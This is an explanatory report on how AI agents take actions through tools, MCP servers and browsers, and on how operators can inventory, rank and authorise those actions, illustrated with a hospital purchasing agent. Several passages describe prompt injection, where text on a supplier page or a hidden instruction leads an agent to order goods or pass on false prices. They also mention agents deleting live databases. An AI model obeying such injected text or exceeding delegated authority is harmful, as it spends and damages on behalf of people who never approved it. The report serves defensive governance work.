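# How AI systems act on the world, and how those actions can be governed

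## How an AI system's output becomes an action

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or calling outside services. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model alone can draft an email or describe an investment strategy, but it needs tools to send the email or make the trade. A channel is any route by which an AI system's output changes something outside the system, such as a payment, an order, an official record or a machine. Governing an agent's actions mostly means deciding what may pass through each channel and who can stop it.

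In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI purchasing agent that reads stock levels and places 200 orders a day. Of these, 190 average €200 and 10 average €8,000. The small orders total €38,000 and the large ones €80,000, so one order in twenty accounts for about two thirds of the day's spending. The hospital is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and gives it its tools. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the model provider. Each supplier is an interface owner, the party that runs a system on which the agent acts.

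### The tool-call cycle

The cycle begins with a definition of each tool, which software inserts into the text that the model reads along with its task. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a tool definition consists of a name, a plain-language explanation of when to use the tool, and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the values the tool accepts. The hospital might define a read_stock tool, which takes an item code, and a place_order tool, which takes an item code, a quantity and a supplier.

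The model can then output a tool call instead of an ordinary answer. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given values, such as place_order for 40 boxes of gloves. The call does not place the order itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The hospital's program has to read the call, pick out the values and send a request to the supplier, together with a credential (a key or token that the supplier's system accepts as proof of permission). The supplier's system returns an order number or an error. The program passes that result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another call. A single response can contain several calls.

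So ordinary software handles the step between the call and its execution. That software can refuse the call, and it can supply values that the model never gets to write. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in what the program already knows, and gives the example of a refund tool that takes no values because the program adds the order number itself. OpenAI offers this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also works as a control. If the hospital's program always adds the delivery address, no error by the model can send the gloves elsewhere. The schema gives much weaker protection. It can require a quantity to be a whole number, but that rule allows an order of 4,000 boxes as well as one of 40.

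For some tools, the operator ordinarily can't intervene between the model's output and the action. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and one request from the operator can set off several searches or code runs before any response comes back. The operator can leave such a tool switched off, or turn it on and read afterwards what ran. Anyone planning a per-call check (software outside the model that allows, changes or blocks each tool call before it runs) therefore needs to know first whose machine runs the tool.

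*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats each tool call as the basic unit of analysis, whether it reads or writes data. It does so because whoever asked for the task, whatever chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. At the hospital, a purchasing manager asked for full shelves, the model picked 40 boxes and a supplier, and the hospital's program held the key. The supplier's system received an order with a valid key, but the key does not show that anyone at the hospital wanted that particular order.

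### Four routes

The most restrictive route is a dedicated API (application programming interface), a defined set of requests that one program may send to another. The hospital's programmers write the code behind place_order so that it sends one kind of request to one supplier. The agent can use that tool only to send that kind of request, and the credential can carry a scope, a list of the operations it permits. The drawback is that somebody has to build and maintain a connection to every supplier.

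The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for offering tools to agents, removes much of that labour. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The supplier, or anyone else, runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools. The application that contains the model is the host, and it opens a separate client, or connection program, for each server. The client sends a tools/list request and gets back the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. When the model outputs a call, the client sends a tools/call request with the chosen name and values, and the result returns as before. The Model Context Protocol project makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. Servers are designed not to see the whole conversation.

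Under MCP, whoever runs the server supplies the tool descriptions, and the list of tools may grow or shrink after the hospital has reviewed it. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to distrust a server's own labels on how its tools behave unless they trust the server. It also requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. But it only recommends, with the word "should", that there always be a person able to deny a call. A vendor's statement that its product complies with MCP therefore doesn't establish whether a person sees the orders.

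The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol makes outside checks easier. Web requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a checkpoint program on the network) can authorise or block calls by name without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Values such as the price stay inside the message unless the server's developers have marked them for copying into a header too. A gateway can therefore easily enforce a rule like "no calls to place_order", but to enforce "no orders above €1,000" it has to read the message unless the developers have marked the price for copying.

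A server can also stop halfway through a call to ask for confirmation, which Supabase, a database company, intends to do before running a query that would delete data. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached, so the server has to rely on the client having actually asked someone.

Many suppliers have no API or MCP server, only a website built for people. An AI system can use these websites by controlling a browser or a whole computer. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model outputs a mouse or keyboard action, and the software performs it and takes another screenshot. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a short program to operate the screen. A single program can include many clicks, with loops and conditions.

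A mouse click is much harder to check than a call to a named function. The name place_order shows what the call will do, but a left click 600 pixels from the edge of the screen could confirm an order or close a window. OpenAI's sample code gives an example of a proper check, in which the software locates the one permitted button, refuses clicks anywhere else, and repeats the test just before clicking in case the page has moved.

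When a site requires a login, the user types the password into a form that the model cannot see, and the signed-in session stays open for later tasks until it expires, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Another product, described in OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, works in the user's everyday Chrome browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. Hiding the password protects it but does not limit what an agent can reach through the session. The agent has the same access as the buyer's account, which may include past invoices or the delivery address. An API key limited to placing orders would not give access to those. OpenAI tells users to prefer a connected app over the browser when an app can do the task.

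A website may mistake a browser agent for the customer it is acting for. OpenAI signs the requests from its cloud browser so that sites can identify them, and its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how a site's firewall can verify the signature and let the traffic in. Each site decides whether to do so. The signature establishes that a request came from ChatGPT, but not whether the customer approved a purchase.

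The last route needs no tools. The model lists the steps and a person carries them out. Granados, writing on the site of the Agentic AI Foundation, calls the person the model's "hands" and complains that this is slow and that the model works without seeing the real state of things. A separate problem for governance is that the model's role may go unrecorded. If a hospital buyer types in 200 orders a day straight from the model's list, the effect on the budget may be the same as with an agent, but every order bears the buyer's name, and neither the software logs nor an inventory of API keys will show that AI was involved.

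### From informing to acting alone

How far a system intervenes is partly independent of the route. Five steps cover the range.

| Step | At the hospital | Access the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Reports that gloves will run out on Thursday | Read stock levels |
| Recommend | Proposes 40 boxes from a named supplier | Read stock levels and prices |
| Prepare | Fills in the order; a buyer submits it | Save drafts |
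| Act after approval | Sends the order once a buyer agrees | Place orders |
| Act alone | Sends the order; staff may see it later | Place orders |

An agent's access increases most when it moves from preparing actions to acting after approval. While it only prepares orders, it has no credential that could buy anything, and a software fault results in a bad draft. Once it acts after approval, it has a working credential, and the only thing preventing an order from going through is an approval step, where the action waits until a person agrees to it. If that step fails, or someone turns it off to save time, the agent is acting alone, even though its model and tools haven't changed.

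Permission requests can be very easy to switch off. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, treats autonomy as a matter of how people configure a system, and gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has a mode for skipping these requests. A single product can also work at several levels of autonomy. OpenAI suggests using its cloud browser to compare flights, prepare a booking for the user's approval, and update records in accounting software. OpenAI says the product is designed to ask first when an action could be hard to reverse or could create a financial or legal commitment, so an operator who relies on this is relying on someone else's judgment of which actions are serious.

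### The same model with different tools

Suppose the hospital's model mistakenly concludes that the hospital needs 4,000 boxes of gloves. If its only tool is read_stock, the mistake appears in a report, but if it has place_order and no approval step, the gloves are delivered. Stein sorts tools into those for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside). He argues that the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour does damage. His examples include agents that mistakenly deleted live databases, which they could do because they had tools to modify them.

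The argument holds best for narrow tools. Stein also separates tools that do one thing, such as sending a particular cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as a web browser or the ability to run any code. With general tools, no one can list all the possible actions. His example is ChatGPT accessing a user's files on Google Drive, which it can do through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or code with the right access token. If an operator removes the Drive tool but leaves the browser signed in, ChatGPT can still reach the files.

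Tools that only read can also create risk. A supplier's web page can contain text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. If the agent can also call place_order, it may carry out that instruction. The hospital would have less to worry about if the agent had only one of these tools, so an agent's tools should be judged together, along with the logins they use. OpenAI described a mode for its Atlas browser in which the agent uses no existing cookies and starts logged out. The model and browser are the same in this mode, but the agent can no longer spend from an account the user had left open.

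### Who can place a check

The model provider can train the model to ask before it buys, and can add checks on its own servers. OpenAI, for instance, has an additional model check each sign-in request in the cloud browser for signs of phishing. But the provider can't tell whether an €8,000 purchase is routine for that hospital department unless someone tells it. And if the hospital runs a downloadable model on its own machines, the provider sees none of the traffic.

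The operator is better placed than anyone to control tools that run on its side, because every call and result passes through its software. It also picks the tools, holds the credentials and knows the budget, but it benefits from fewer interruptions. One company can also hold more than one role. If a hospital uses ChatGPT's cloud browser for its purchasing, OpenAI runs the model, the browser and the confirmation prompt, and the hospital controls little beyond the site permissions and its answers to the prompts.

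The interface owner can refuse an order regardless of what the other two have done. For example, a supplier that holds every order above €5,000 until someone at the hospital confirms it by telephone would catch large orders even if an attacker had taken over the hospital's software. But the supplier sees only the orders it receives, so it would not know that the agent had bought the same gloves from a competitor ten minutes earlier.

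## Listing the channels and ranking the actions

Before the hospital decides where to place its checks, it needs to know everything its purchasing agent can do. It can find out by listing the agent's channels. The list should include the permissions behind each tool and the people outside the hospital who would be affected. The hospital can then rank the actions, since some checks are expensive, especially those that take up a buyer's time, and it can't apply every check to every call.

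### Making the inventory

The inventory starts with the tool definitions that the hospital's software sends to the model. Whoever compiles it should copy them from the running system, because the design documents may omit tools added later. Tools that the model provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, belong on the list even though they use no hospital credential. For each MCP server, the list should name the publisher and the date of the review, since the publisher can add tools after the review.

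The next step is to find the credential each tool uses and what it permits. The hospital's programmers meant place_order only to place orders, but its key may also work for cancelling orders or changing the delivery address. The agent can't do either while the hospital's program sends only orders, but a second tool that reuses the key might allow both. The supplier's account settings show everything the key permits, while the hospital's own code may not.

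The inventory then lists what someone could change with each credential and whom outside the organisation that would affect. Suppose the hospital's agent also has an email tool and a browser signed in to one supplier's website.

| Tool | Credential | What the credential can change | Who is affected outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_stock | Read-only key to the stock database | Nothing | Nobody directly |
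| place_order | Supplier's API key | Orders, cancellations, delivery address | The supplier and its other customers |
| send_email | Purchasing department's mailbox | Messages sent in the department's name; stored mail | Anyone with an email address |
| Browser | A buyer's login | Whatever the buyer can change on the site | The supplier, the buyer, and others the site can reach |

The last column covers third parties as well as the other party to a deal. For example, a mistaken order for 4,000 boxes of gloves costs the hospital money, but it may also empty the supplier's warehouse and leave other hospitals short.

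A search of the hospital's own software will miss some channels. Staff may be typing in a model's suggestions by hand, so someone has to ask them. Software bought from another company may also contain an agent. Bought-in AI is common in UK finance. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they considered highly material, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). For the highly material ones, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. If the hospital fills in a row from a vendor's statement, it should record that in the inventory, because nobody at the hospital has tested the statement.

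### A count of 177,436 tools

Stein compiled a far larger inventory, of the tools that developers publish for agents to use through MCP. He searched GitHub, where developers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates and servers with no stars on GitHub, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to check that each remaining entry was an MCP server. He kept only servers whose documentation clearly defined their tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

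The same model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. To test the sorting, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to follow a large trend, although roughly one label in five is open to dispute.

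A published tool may have no users, so Stein weighted the tools by downloads. He used monthly figures from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software, which covered 3,854 of the servers and 42,498 tools. On this measure, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although they make up only 36% of the published tools.

Download counts, however, don't measure how often agents call a tool. A programmer may install a tool once and let an agent call it thousands of times, or install it and never use it. The figures also leave out many tools that run on remote servers and the ready-made connections inside chatbots, and they over-represent software developers. IT tools account for 90% of the downloads, compared with 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, whose counts include remotely hosted servers. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what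 developers are trying out. The rise to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install tools with which an agent could change something, but it doesn't show what share of agents' calls change anything.

He also found that official servers, published by registered companies such as PayPal or Google, account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The other 33 million are of servers from other publishers. In one case he found, an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products. Hospital staff could likewise have connected an agent to a service before any official connection existed, so whoever makes the inventory has to check staff machines for unofficial connections.

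The share of new MCP servers showing signs of help from AI coding agents rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If tools take less human labour to build, a yearly inventory will go out of date sooner.

### Why a browser makes the list incomplete

Stein's distinction between narrow and general-purpose tools matters even more for an inventory. General-purpose tools make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, and he finds they account for much of the growth in action tools. These figures are rougher than those for action tools. Stein had a model label whole servers and applied each label to every tool on the server. When six experts each labelled 100 servers, their labels matched the model's 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3.

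The hospital can work out a narrow tool's possible actions from the tool's code and credential. A browser's possible actions depend on the websites it can open and the accounts it can use there. If the supplier adds a button for monthly repeat orders, the agent gains a new action even though nobody at the hospital has changed anything. The agent might also open an account with a supplier the hospital has never used.

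For a browser, the inventory should therefore record limits instead of actions. The limits include the sites the browser may open, the accounts it is signed in to, and everything a person could do with each account. If the hospital has set no limit on sites, the entry should be "any website". For tools that let an agent write and run its own code, the entry should likewise list the networks, files and keys that the code can reach.

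### Five criteria for ranking

Reversibility comes first because it determines how much harm a mistake does if it is discovered late. It often depends on time. The hospital may be able to cancel an order for free until the supplier dispatches it at four o'clock, but only at great expense afterwards. The inventory entry should therefore give the deadline rather than a plain "yes".

The size of the possible loss should reflect the worst single action the systems would allow, not the average one. The hospital's large orders average €8,000, but if neither place_order nor the supplier sets a maximum, a single mistaken order could cost far more. The same column should include other losses, such as injury or the disclosure of private information, even though they are hard to express in euros.

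Speed matters because an agent can repeat a small mistake many times before anyone sees it. A rough estimate of the exposure is

loss per action × actions per hour × hours until someone notices.

If a fault makes the agent place a €200 order every minute for eight hours overnight, the hospital will have ordered €96,000 of goods by morning, more than the total for its ten large orders on a normal day. A ranking based only on the price of each order would put these purchases near the bottom.

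Reach is the number of people and organisations a mistake affects, directly or through other agents. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a flaw in one of those models passes to every agent built on it. If fifty hospitals use the same model for purchasing, all fifty might over-order gloves in the same week, and none could tell from its own records that the others had done the same.

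Autonomy differs from the other criteria because the operator can change it overnight with a setting. It is best to rank each action as if the agent acted alone, and then compare that rank with the agent's actual autonomy. Otherwise an approval step would lower an action's rank, and the hospital could cite the low rank as a reason to remove the step.

On these criteria, the hospital might rank its agent's actions as follows, with the most serious at the top.

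| Action | Can the hospital undo it? | Possible loss | Speed | Reach | Autonomy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy through the signed-in browser | Depends on the site | Up to the account's credit limit | Minutes per purchase | Every site open to the browser | Acts alone |
| Order above €1,000 | Until dispatch | €8,000 on average, with no maximum | Normally 10 a day | Supplier and its other customers | Acts after approval |
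| Order up to €1,000 | Until dispatch | €200 on average | Normally 190 a day, but could be one a minute | Supplier and its other customers | Acts alone |
| Email a supplier | No | Usually small | Seconds | Any email address | Acts alone |
| Read stock levels | Nothing to undo | None directly | Seconds | Hospital only | Acts alone |

Some of these positions are debatable. The hospital can't unsend an email, but the agent mostly uses email to ask when a delivery will arrive, so sending emails ranks below placing small orders that the hospital could still cancel. If suppliers treat an emailed acceptance of a price as binding, sending emails belongs near the top. It is therefore better to keep the criteria in separate columns than to combine them into a single score, where a slow pace could offset an enormous loss.

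The table also shows that someone approves large orders placed through the API, but the agent buys without approval through the browser, where the same purchase is harder to limit. The hospital could close this gap by removing the browser's login or by having the agent fill the basket and a person place the order.

### Scoring actions from outside

Researchers who study many organisations at once can't ask each one for details such as when its suppliers dispatch orders, so they rank actions more crudely. Stein matched each tool to a task and an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. Workers surveyed for O\*NET reported what effect their decisions usually have on other people, or on their employer's reputation or finances, and their answers give each occupation a score from 0 to 100. Stein treats tools for occupations scoring below 50 as low-stakes and those for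 occupations above 75 as high-stakes. Most action tools fall in between, and file editing is the typical case, but he finds fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

This method can track a whole market over time, but it scores a tool by the kind of work it is suited for. The hospital's place_order tool would get the same score whether the order was for €200 or €80,000.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) scores individual tool calls. The company took a random sample of 998,481 calls from its public API and had its own model, Claude, rate each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Claude saw the context of each call, such as the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, so this method could in principle distinguish a €200 order from an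 €80,000 one. But Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and relied on Claude's general judgment. It describes the scores as useful for comparing actions but much less meaningful on their own.

Anthropic grouped similar tool calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously for profit scored only 2.2, despite scoring 7.7 for autonomy. One reason to rank record retrieval high is that nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical record, so an agent's read-only tools belong in the ranking too. The low risk score for trading is harder to accept. It may reflect small sums or simulated trades, but the published averages don't show whether it does.

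### How common the serious actions are

Anthropic's overall figures look reassuring. Claude classified only 0.8% of the calls as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Nearly half were for software engineering, where people can often test the result before relying on it.

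A small share of calls can still account for most of the risk. Suppose the hospital's agent reads stock levels five times for every order, making 1,200 calls a day. The ten large orders are about 0.8% of those calls, the same share that Claude judged irreversible in Anthropic's sample, but they make up two thirds of the day's spending. Counting calls also gives more weight to agents that make many small ones, such as programming agents that repeatedly edit the same files. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of the study.

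The ratings also have weaknesses. Claude made them all, privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and validation showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the 80% as an upper bound on direct human oversight. But customers may have safeguards that don't show up in the calls. Anthropic also couldn't tell simulated actions from real ones. It believes that many of the riskiest calls, including apparent thefts of data, came from security tests, and it doesn't know whether any of the financial trades took place. The sample covers only one provider's customers, in late 2025 and early 2026.

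Surveys approach the question from the operators' side. The Bank of England and the FCA published theirs in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, and 80% of these had deployed agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by autonomy, in which a firm could fall into several groups:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
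|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Nearly half of these firms let agents carry out some actions, but only about two firms give them broad autonomy. The actions are mostly modest. The most common agents are for office productivity and coding, and at most 9% of firms use agents, or plan to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Legal 500 cautions that the results may not hold for the whole sector. Ten respondents also accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported in the wider survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

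EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a broader survey of 1,754 senior leaders across business and government, found much more delegation. In that survey, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. A hospital whose agent buys €200 of gloves could truthfully say that it lets an agent initiate financial transactions, while a bank asked about initiating payments may be thinking of its customers' money.

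## Establishing who an agent is and whom it acts for

The riskiest action in the hospital's ranking is buying through a browser with a buyer's own login. The supplier's website relies on one password to establish which software is calling, whom it acts for, and what authority it has. The site treats whoever logs in as the buyer, at the keyboard and acting for herself, with all her account's permissions. If an agent is using the browser, the site misidentifies it as the buyer, who has probably given it more authority than she intended.

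Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether to allow it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack a person's permission for a particular request. That permission and its limits make up the agent's delegated authority.

### A delegated login, step by step

OAuth is a standard by which a user grants one program limited access to another without giving away a password. MCP uses it as the main way to authorise agents, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the hospital, a typical OAuth login would go like this:

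1. The hospital registers its purchasing program with the supplier, which gives the program an identifier and a secret of its own.
2. The program sends the buyer's browser to the supplier's login page, along with its identifier and the scopes it wants. Here they are read_prices and create_orders.
3. The buyer logs in on that page, so neither the program nor the model sees her password. The page lists the scopes, and she agrees or refuses.
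4. The supplier sends the browser back with a one-time code. The program exchanges the code and its secret for an access token, a string of characters that represents this grant.
5. The program attaches the token to each request. The supplier's system checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scopes cover the operation. A request to change the delivery address fails, because the buyer never granted that scope.

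The access token might expire after an hour. But the supplier may also issue a refresh token, which the program can use to get new access tokens without asking the buyer again, so a single click on "agree" can give the agent access for months.

The buyer or the supplier can end that access by revoking the grant. The refresh token then stops working, but an access token already in use may keep working until it expires, because some systems check only its signature and expiry time. If a faulty agent were again placing a €200 order every minute, it could order up to €12,000 of goods after the revocation with one-hour tokens, or up to €1,000 with five-minute tokens.

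Scopes are also coarse. The scope create_orders allows both an order for €200 and one for €80,000. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the program ask for a narrower permission, such as glove orders of up to €1,000, but the supplier has to support the extension and compare each order with what the buyer agreed to.

If the agent works overnight for the whole purchasing department, there may be no buyer to ask. OAuth has a variant for this case that lets the program get a token using only its own secret. The supplier can then tell that the hospital's program is calling, but the token doesn't identify a person, so the hospital has to keep its own record of who set the task.

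### Passwords, keys and stolen tokens

| Question | Buyer's password | API key | OAuth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which software is calling? | Looks like the buyer | Any program that has the key | The registered program, unless someone has stolen the token |
| For whom? | The buyer | The account that created the key | The buyer who agreed |
| With what authority? | Everything her account allows | Whatever the key allows, often a great deal | The scopes she agreed to |

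If the buyer shares her password with the agent, the supplier's log attributes every order to her. If she disputes one, the supplier can't tell from the log whether she or the agent placed it. If the hospital changes the password to cut off the agent, it also disrupts the buyer's access. Some banks refuse agents that log in with a customer's password, and Amazon is in a legal dispute with the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops through customers' accounts. Even so, NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes giving credentials to agents as common among individuals and employees. It argues that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure path is also the easy one.

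An agent can get a password without anyone having planned it. An MCP server can pause a call to ask the user a question, and a malicious or careless server could ask for a login. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature to request sensitive information. An agent that runs on the buyer's laptop, under her user account, may not need the password, since it can already act as her. NIST suggests confining such an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run code but has little access to anything else.

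Another weakness of API keys and ordinary access tokens is that they work for anyone who holds them. If the hospital's program writes its token into a log file, anyone who can read the file can place orders. One defence is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties the token to a private key that stays with the program. The program signs every request with that key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

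### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to handle the day's small orders. The purchasing agent passes an order for gloves to an ordering agent, which uses a quote agent to look up prices. Each agent should get only the authority its part of the job requires.

| Agent | What it may do | Spending limit | Authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Read stock and prices, place and cancel orders | €1,000 per order, €40,000 in all | At midnight |
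| Ordering agent | Read glove prices, place one glove order | €1,000 | After an hour |
| Quote agent | Read glove prices at two suppliers | Nothing | After ten minutes |

An OAuth extension called token exchange can produce these narrower credentials. The purchasing agent's software presents its token to the server that issues tokens and gets back a narrower one for the ordering agent. The new token can name the buyer, the purchasing agent and the ordering agent, so the record of the glove order can show the whole chain. Token exchange doesn't require the new token to be narrower, so the issuing server needs a rule against granting more than the old token allowed. Engineers are also developing a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry this information along the chain and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step.

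If the quote agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to buy 4,000 boxes, it can't obey because its token doesn't cover orders. But it can report a false price to the ordering agent, which has authority to buy and may then choose the wrong supplier. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Surapani and colleagues therefore track where information came from separately from who delegated authority to whom, because authority passes down the chain from the buyer while information from untrusted websites passes up it. The decision on an order must consider both.

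Narrow grants can also add up to a broad one. If the purchasing agent starts 50 ordering agents with €1,000 each, none can exceed its own limit, but together they can spend €50,000, €10,000 more than the buyer allowed. To prevent this, the issuing server has to deduct every grant from one shared budget. Data can accumulate in a similar way. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. Surapani and colleagues count limits on aggregation among the field's main unsolved problems.

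All three agents in this example belong to the hospital, which can withdraw their credentials at any time, but it can't do the same to a supplier's sales agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems shared under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. It argues that at each step from the first to the last, more of the controls are outside the deploying organisation's power, and it lists agent identity standards among the things still missing.

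### Identifiers and signed requests

The record of a chain is useful only if each agent has its own name. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) calls for organisations to give each agent a distinct identity, with its own lifecycle and accountability. Much of the technology for doing this inside a company already exists. A framework called SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and the SCIM standard can create, update and withdraw identities across many systems. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, is more cautious, and told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed results from identity systems than those systems can yet deliver.

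It is also unclear what should count as the same agent. Booth and colleagues ask which facts an agent's identity must include, whether those facts should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisations. Suppose the hospital replaces the model but keeps the agent's name and credentials. To the supplier it is the same agent, although it may now behave differently. A new identifier for every model or task would make the log more exact, but the supplier couldn't build a history of how the agent behaves.

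On the open web, the main proposal is to sign requests, as OpenAI does for its cloud browser. The agent's provider publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. Its software signs parts of each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Anyone can copy a label such as "shopping agent", but nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. If the signature covers the time and the site's address, websites can reject a copy that an eavesdropper sends later or to a different site.

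If the hospital's buyer and a thief both use the same cloud browser, the signatures on their requests look alike. The supplier needs something else, such as an OAuth token, to find out whom the agent acts for and what it may do. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to give agents credentials bound to particular users, but NIST says that work is at an early stage.

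### What NIST has published so far

In January, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked for ways to measure and improve the security of agents. In February, NIST (2026) described an AI Agent Standards Initiative that includes research into agent authentication and identity. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the work isn't binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and buyers require.

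The concept paper on agent identity came out the same month from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercially available technology. It consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to set minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. It also lists standards to try, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help the hospital manage its own purchasing agent but not help the supplier deal with a stranger's agent on its website.

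The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles cover consumer as well as business uses, so they are broader than the initial project. NIST concedes that current standards and technology can't fully meet all ten.

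NIST plans to end the project with a practice guide containing working examples and build details, but the guide doesn't exist yet. By mid-November 2026, NIST had released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as "potential" and invited further comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a NIST talk that month, called the demonstration "planned". A hospital that needs rules for its agents now can use the ten principles as a checklist, but it can't yet copy a working NIST design.

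### Know-Your-Agent

On the consumer side, the Singapore-based payments company Ant International announced a plan with Visa and Mastercard in September 2026 for a shared framework called Know-Your-Agent. The name alludes to the know-your-customer checks that banks carry out. Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag* describes three parts. Each agent would have to be traceable to a validated operator, cardholder or business. The companies would assess agents against common requirements for security and behaviour. They would also monitor transactions continuously, combining identity and payment signals.

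The plan builds on protocols that the three companies had launched separately. It would connect card networks with digital wallets, more than 50 of which are linked to Ant's Alipay+ service. Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant International's chief innovation officer, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant wouldn't have to register again with Visa or Mastercard. But each network keeps its own approval and risk procedures, so Visa might still refuse payments from an agent registered with Ant. The companies haven't explained how much weight one network would give to another's assessment.

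They also haven't published a timetable, a technical specification or a list of the shops and banks that will test the framework. Realtid adds that nobody has settled who is liable for a mistaken purchase, how disputes would work or what data the companies would share. If a shopper's agent buys the wrong flight, the framework as announced could help identify the agent and the person behind it, but it doesn't establish who pays for the ticket.

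### Enforcement, privacy and intention

Identifiers have little effect unless interface owners require them, because a dishonest operator can leave its agent's requests unsigned. A shop that blocks signed agents but treats unsigned ones as human visitors gives operators a reason to hide their agents. The hospital's supplier can require a registered credential for every API order, since its system can reject any request without one. On its website, the supplier has to tell software from people, which NIST says businesses may struggle to do when users share their passwords. Payment networks can enforce a requirement more easily, because a card purchase needs their approval whichever website the agent uses. An identity rule is therefore easiest to enforce for APIs and payments, and much harder to enforce for agents that only read pages or post messages.

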